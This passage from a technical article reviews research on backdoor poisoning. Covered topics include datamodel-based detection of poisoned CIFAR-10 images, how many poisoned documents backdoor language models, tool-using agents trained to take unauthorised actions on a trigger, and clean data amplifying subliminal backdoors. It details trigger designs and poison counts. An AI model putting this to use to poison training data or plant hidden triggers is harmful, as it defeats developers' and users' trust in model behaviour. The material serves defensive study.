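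The predictions are accurate even though training a deep network is far from linear. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins. They averaged the true margins over 100 models per subset to remove most of the variation between seeds.

The weights also give an estimate of feature strength. All the subsets have the same size, so one more triggered image means one fewer ordinary image. The estimated strength at z is therefore

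average weight of the examples with the feature − average weight of the examples without it

If these averages are 0.80 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.79. Averaging the estimate over every z with the feature gives the strength of the feature.

A linear datamodel has the same slope at every k, so it can't reproduce the whole curve in the table. If p training examples have the feature and each subset contains a fraction α of the data, most subsets contain about αp of those examples. The regression therefore estimates the slope near k = αp, which is s(αp).

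Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is at most C√ε × n^(1/4), where ε bounds the datamodel's mean squared error, n is the number of training examples and C is an unspecified constant. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/4) is about 15. If 500 poisoned images raise the margin by 8, their average strength is only 0.016. Even with C = 1, the bound is smaller than that only if ε is about a millionth or less. Their experiments provide better support for the estimate, since the estimates for poisoned images closely followed the strengths measured directly.

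### The trigger as the strongest feature

A trigger is itself a feature, so the defender needs an assumption to distinguish it from the others. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by some positive amount δ than every other feature with the same number p of supporting examples.

Their first reason is that an effective attack must raise the margin from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large at some k. The second is that if another feature with the same support were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the attacker's trigger first.

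Under this assumption, poisoned images form a group whose members strongly raise one another's margins. Finding the best such group exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know its size, so the method approximates:

1. Choose one of ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120 images.
2. Start with a random group and keep swapping members for non-members while this improves the group's total.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each size.
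4. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, with less credit for large groups.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new model.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. For the "strength" column, they used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's strength at every training image. The "detector" column shows results for the search above, which doesn't use that list.

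| Attack | Stated poisoning rate | AUROC, strength | AUROC, detector | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9%, then 99.3% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, images made harder | 1.5% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
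| Clean-label, images made harder | 5% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

The strength AUROC was at least 97% in seven of the eight settings, which shows that triggered images respond to the poison more than clean images do. Khaddaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumption holds, but the assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equal support. Nobody could list all those features to check this. The results after removal are more convincing, because the detector had to find the poison without being given the trigger.

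The detector doesn't have to find every poisoned image, because any that remain may be too few for the model to learn the trigger. In the dirty-label attacks with a 1.5% poisoning rate, it discards 5,000 images to catch 750 poisoned ones. In the last setting, the attack success rate was 26% with Jin and colleagues' method and 3.4% with this one. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, and the method required about a day of training on 16 graphics processors for each dataset.

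### Where the response is already flat

The strength AUROC of 60.9% came from a very effective attack that poisoned 2,500 images. Random halves of the data contained about 1,250 of them, and almost always between 1,177 and 1,323. Adding poisoned images within that range hardly changed the margin on triggered images, because the model had already learned the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues then trained on random subsets with 30% of the data, which contain about 750 poisoned images. The strength was much higher at that point on the curve, and the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The detector's results for this attack also come from the smaller subsets.

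The invented table shows the same problem. With α = ½, the method measures a trigger strength of 0.8 at k = 4. With α = ¾, it measures zero at k = 6. Suppose a natural feature, also found in eight images, has a strength of 0.5 at every k. The trigger is stronger than this feature at k = 4 but weaker at k = 6, although over all seven steps the trigger raises the margin by 8.0 and the natural feature raises it by only 3.5.

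The argument for the assumption therefore shows only that an effective attack must have high strength at some k, whereas the method needs high strength at αp. An attacker who adds more poison than necessary can move αp onto the flat part of the curve. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by plotting the margin against the number of poisoned images, which a defender can't do. A defender could instead try several values of α, but would have to train a new set of models for each.

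Large and small subsets have opposite weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every large subset contains many similar photographs, leaving out any one of them doesn't change the prediction, so each gets almost no weight even though their combined effect is large. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, which reveals its effect. But when a prediction depends on only a few training images, small subsets usually lack those too, and the regression spreads their effect over many other images.

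### Count or fraction

Strength is a function of the number of poisoned examples, but most papers report the poisoning rate. The difference matters when datasets grow. For a corpus ten times as large, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples if the backdoor requires a fixed fraction of the data, but no more than before if it requires a fixed number.

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining language models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half as much and twice as much clean text.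 With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

The measure of the attack's success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the text the model generated after it. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

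In this comparison, the larger models had more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also more parameters, which could help them learn from fewer examples, so the two effects might cancel out. The extra runs on the smaller models change only the amount of clean text, but by no more than a factor of four. Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

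"Near-constant" also allows some growth. The number of poisoned documents needed was between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the clean text grew by a factor of 22. The number would then scale with the amount of clean text raised to a power of up to 0.3, compared with a power of 1 if a fixed fraction of the data had to be poisoned. The similar results at 250 documents suggest that the true growth is smaller.

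The timing of the poisoned examples matters as well as their number. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Packing more poisoned examples into each batch increased the total number needed. They suggest the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

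Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools. A run counted as successful if the backdoor trigger made the model take an unauthorised action at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, so these runs test dilution over a much narrower range than the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

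Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A smooth curve like g(k) can therefore be an average of runs where the attack mostly fails and runs where it mostly succeeds.

The clean examples were still important because they kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues checked how often the successful models took the unauthorised action without the trigger. The rate was at most 2% of prompts for 31 of the 36 models whose poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, but for only 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

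The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the model and the behaviour. Lelle needed about 23 poisoned prompts for a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the behaviour had to survive several later stages of training, 2,500 poisoned documents gave a success rate of only 1.4% in a single run.

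Theory doesn't yet explain why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough as the clean data grow. Under Seddik and Seddik's scaling laws, a fixed number of poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger as the clean data grow, although they present the laws as a mechanism consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues. With 22 times as much clean data, the trigger must be 2.2 to 4.7 times as strong, depending on whether the model learns a feature for it. Similarly, Peinemann and colleagues prove a guarantee for one poisoned example, but that example must be longer as the dataset grows.

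### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

In all these experiments, more clean data either weakens the backdoor, leaves it about as strong, or makes it more specific to the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that more clean data can also strengthen the backdoor.

One experiment by Clarke and colleagues closely resembles the running example. They took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the larger dataset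 alone doesn't explain the increase.

Without the clean digits, every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data had the label 7, so the network could fit the labels from the digits' shapes and rely little on the patch. With the clean digits included, it could no longer fit the labels from shape alone. Even without them, the patch made the network label nearly every 0 to 4 as 7, but adding them extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

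In another experiment, the poison had no visible effect by itself. Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the replies, which contained only numbers. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data in this way if both start from the same parameters.

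After training on only the 5,000 poisoned sequences, the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. After training on those sequences mixed with 100,000 sequences for other users, written without the German instruction, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned sequences alone for as many steps as the mixed run still gave 0%, and using 20 times as many poisoned sequences gave at most 4.0%.

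They also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and returned to 0% when all the data were poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues also define strength using subsets of a fixed size, so each additional poisoned example replaces a clean one. By that definition, the strength here would start positive and become negative as the poisoned share increased.

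### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a number sequence) and the trigger (the name Michael), and shows the trait (answering in German). Clean examples have only the task feature and lack the trait. The model has a coefficient *u* for the task and *v* for the trigger, and a penalty pulls both towards zero. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, all without the trait.

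With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, fitting the model amounts to minimising

n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v²

where q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q n_c)u = c v

and solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Ordinary questions that mention Michael contain the trigger but not the task, so v is the share of the trait that appears in the answers. Clarke and colleagues assume that relying on a name is harder because it is a small part of a prompt, which makes c much larger than a. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

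| Clean examples | v with 500 poisoned examples | v with 5,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model associates the trait almost entirely with the task, and adding 4,500 more poisoned examples raises v by less than 0.003. The same addition raises v by 0.51 when the dataset also contains 100,000 clean examples.

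The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't strengthen the effect, because q is then 0. Replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions did reduce German answers to 0%. But the formula keeps v below about 0.03 without clean data, regardless of the amount of poison, whereas a second language model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone. At very low poisoning rates, more clean data weakened the effect again, which the formula doesn't predict either. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested the effect in pretraining, and their language-model experiments use only two small models.

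The experiments where only the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter may also have included contrasting clean data. In their fine-tuning runs on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. Any further clean data they added consisted of harmless instructions. The runs therefore don't show what the poison would have done without the matching refusals.

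### Scoring examples one at a time

If the effect of an example depends on the rest of the dataset, no score calculated from that example alone can be reliable. A company that buys training data might fine-tune a model on each supplier's batch separately and look for bad behaviour. The 5,000 German-derived sequences and the 100,000 clean ones would each pass this test, but together they produce a backdoor. Removing the clean sequences would also remove the backdoor, so a large effect on the backdoor doesn't prove that an example is poisoned.

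Datamodels partly avoid this problem because they use random subsets of the whole dataset, which keep roughly the same mix of clean and poisoned examples. But their weights apply only to that mix. Linear datamodels and sums of individual influences also have no term for two examples that matter only in combination. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples and reports that this works substantially better than earlier influence-based methods.

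Scoring individual examples can still work well when the defender has the trained model and has seen the backdoor triggered. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. The researchers started from a prompt that triggered the backdoor and searched for the examples responsible. Methods that compare gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.
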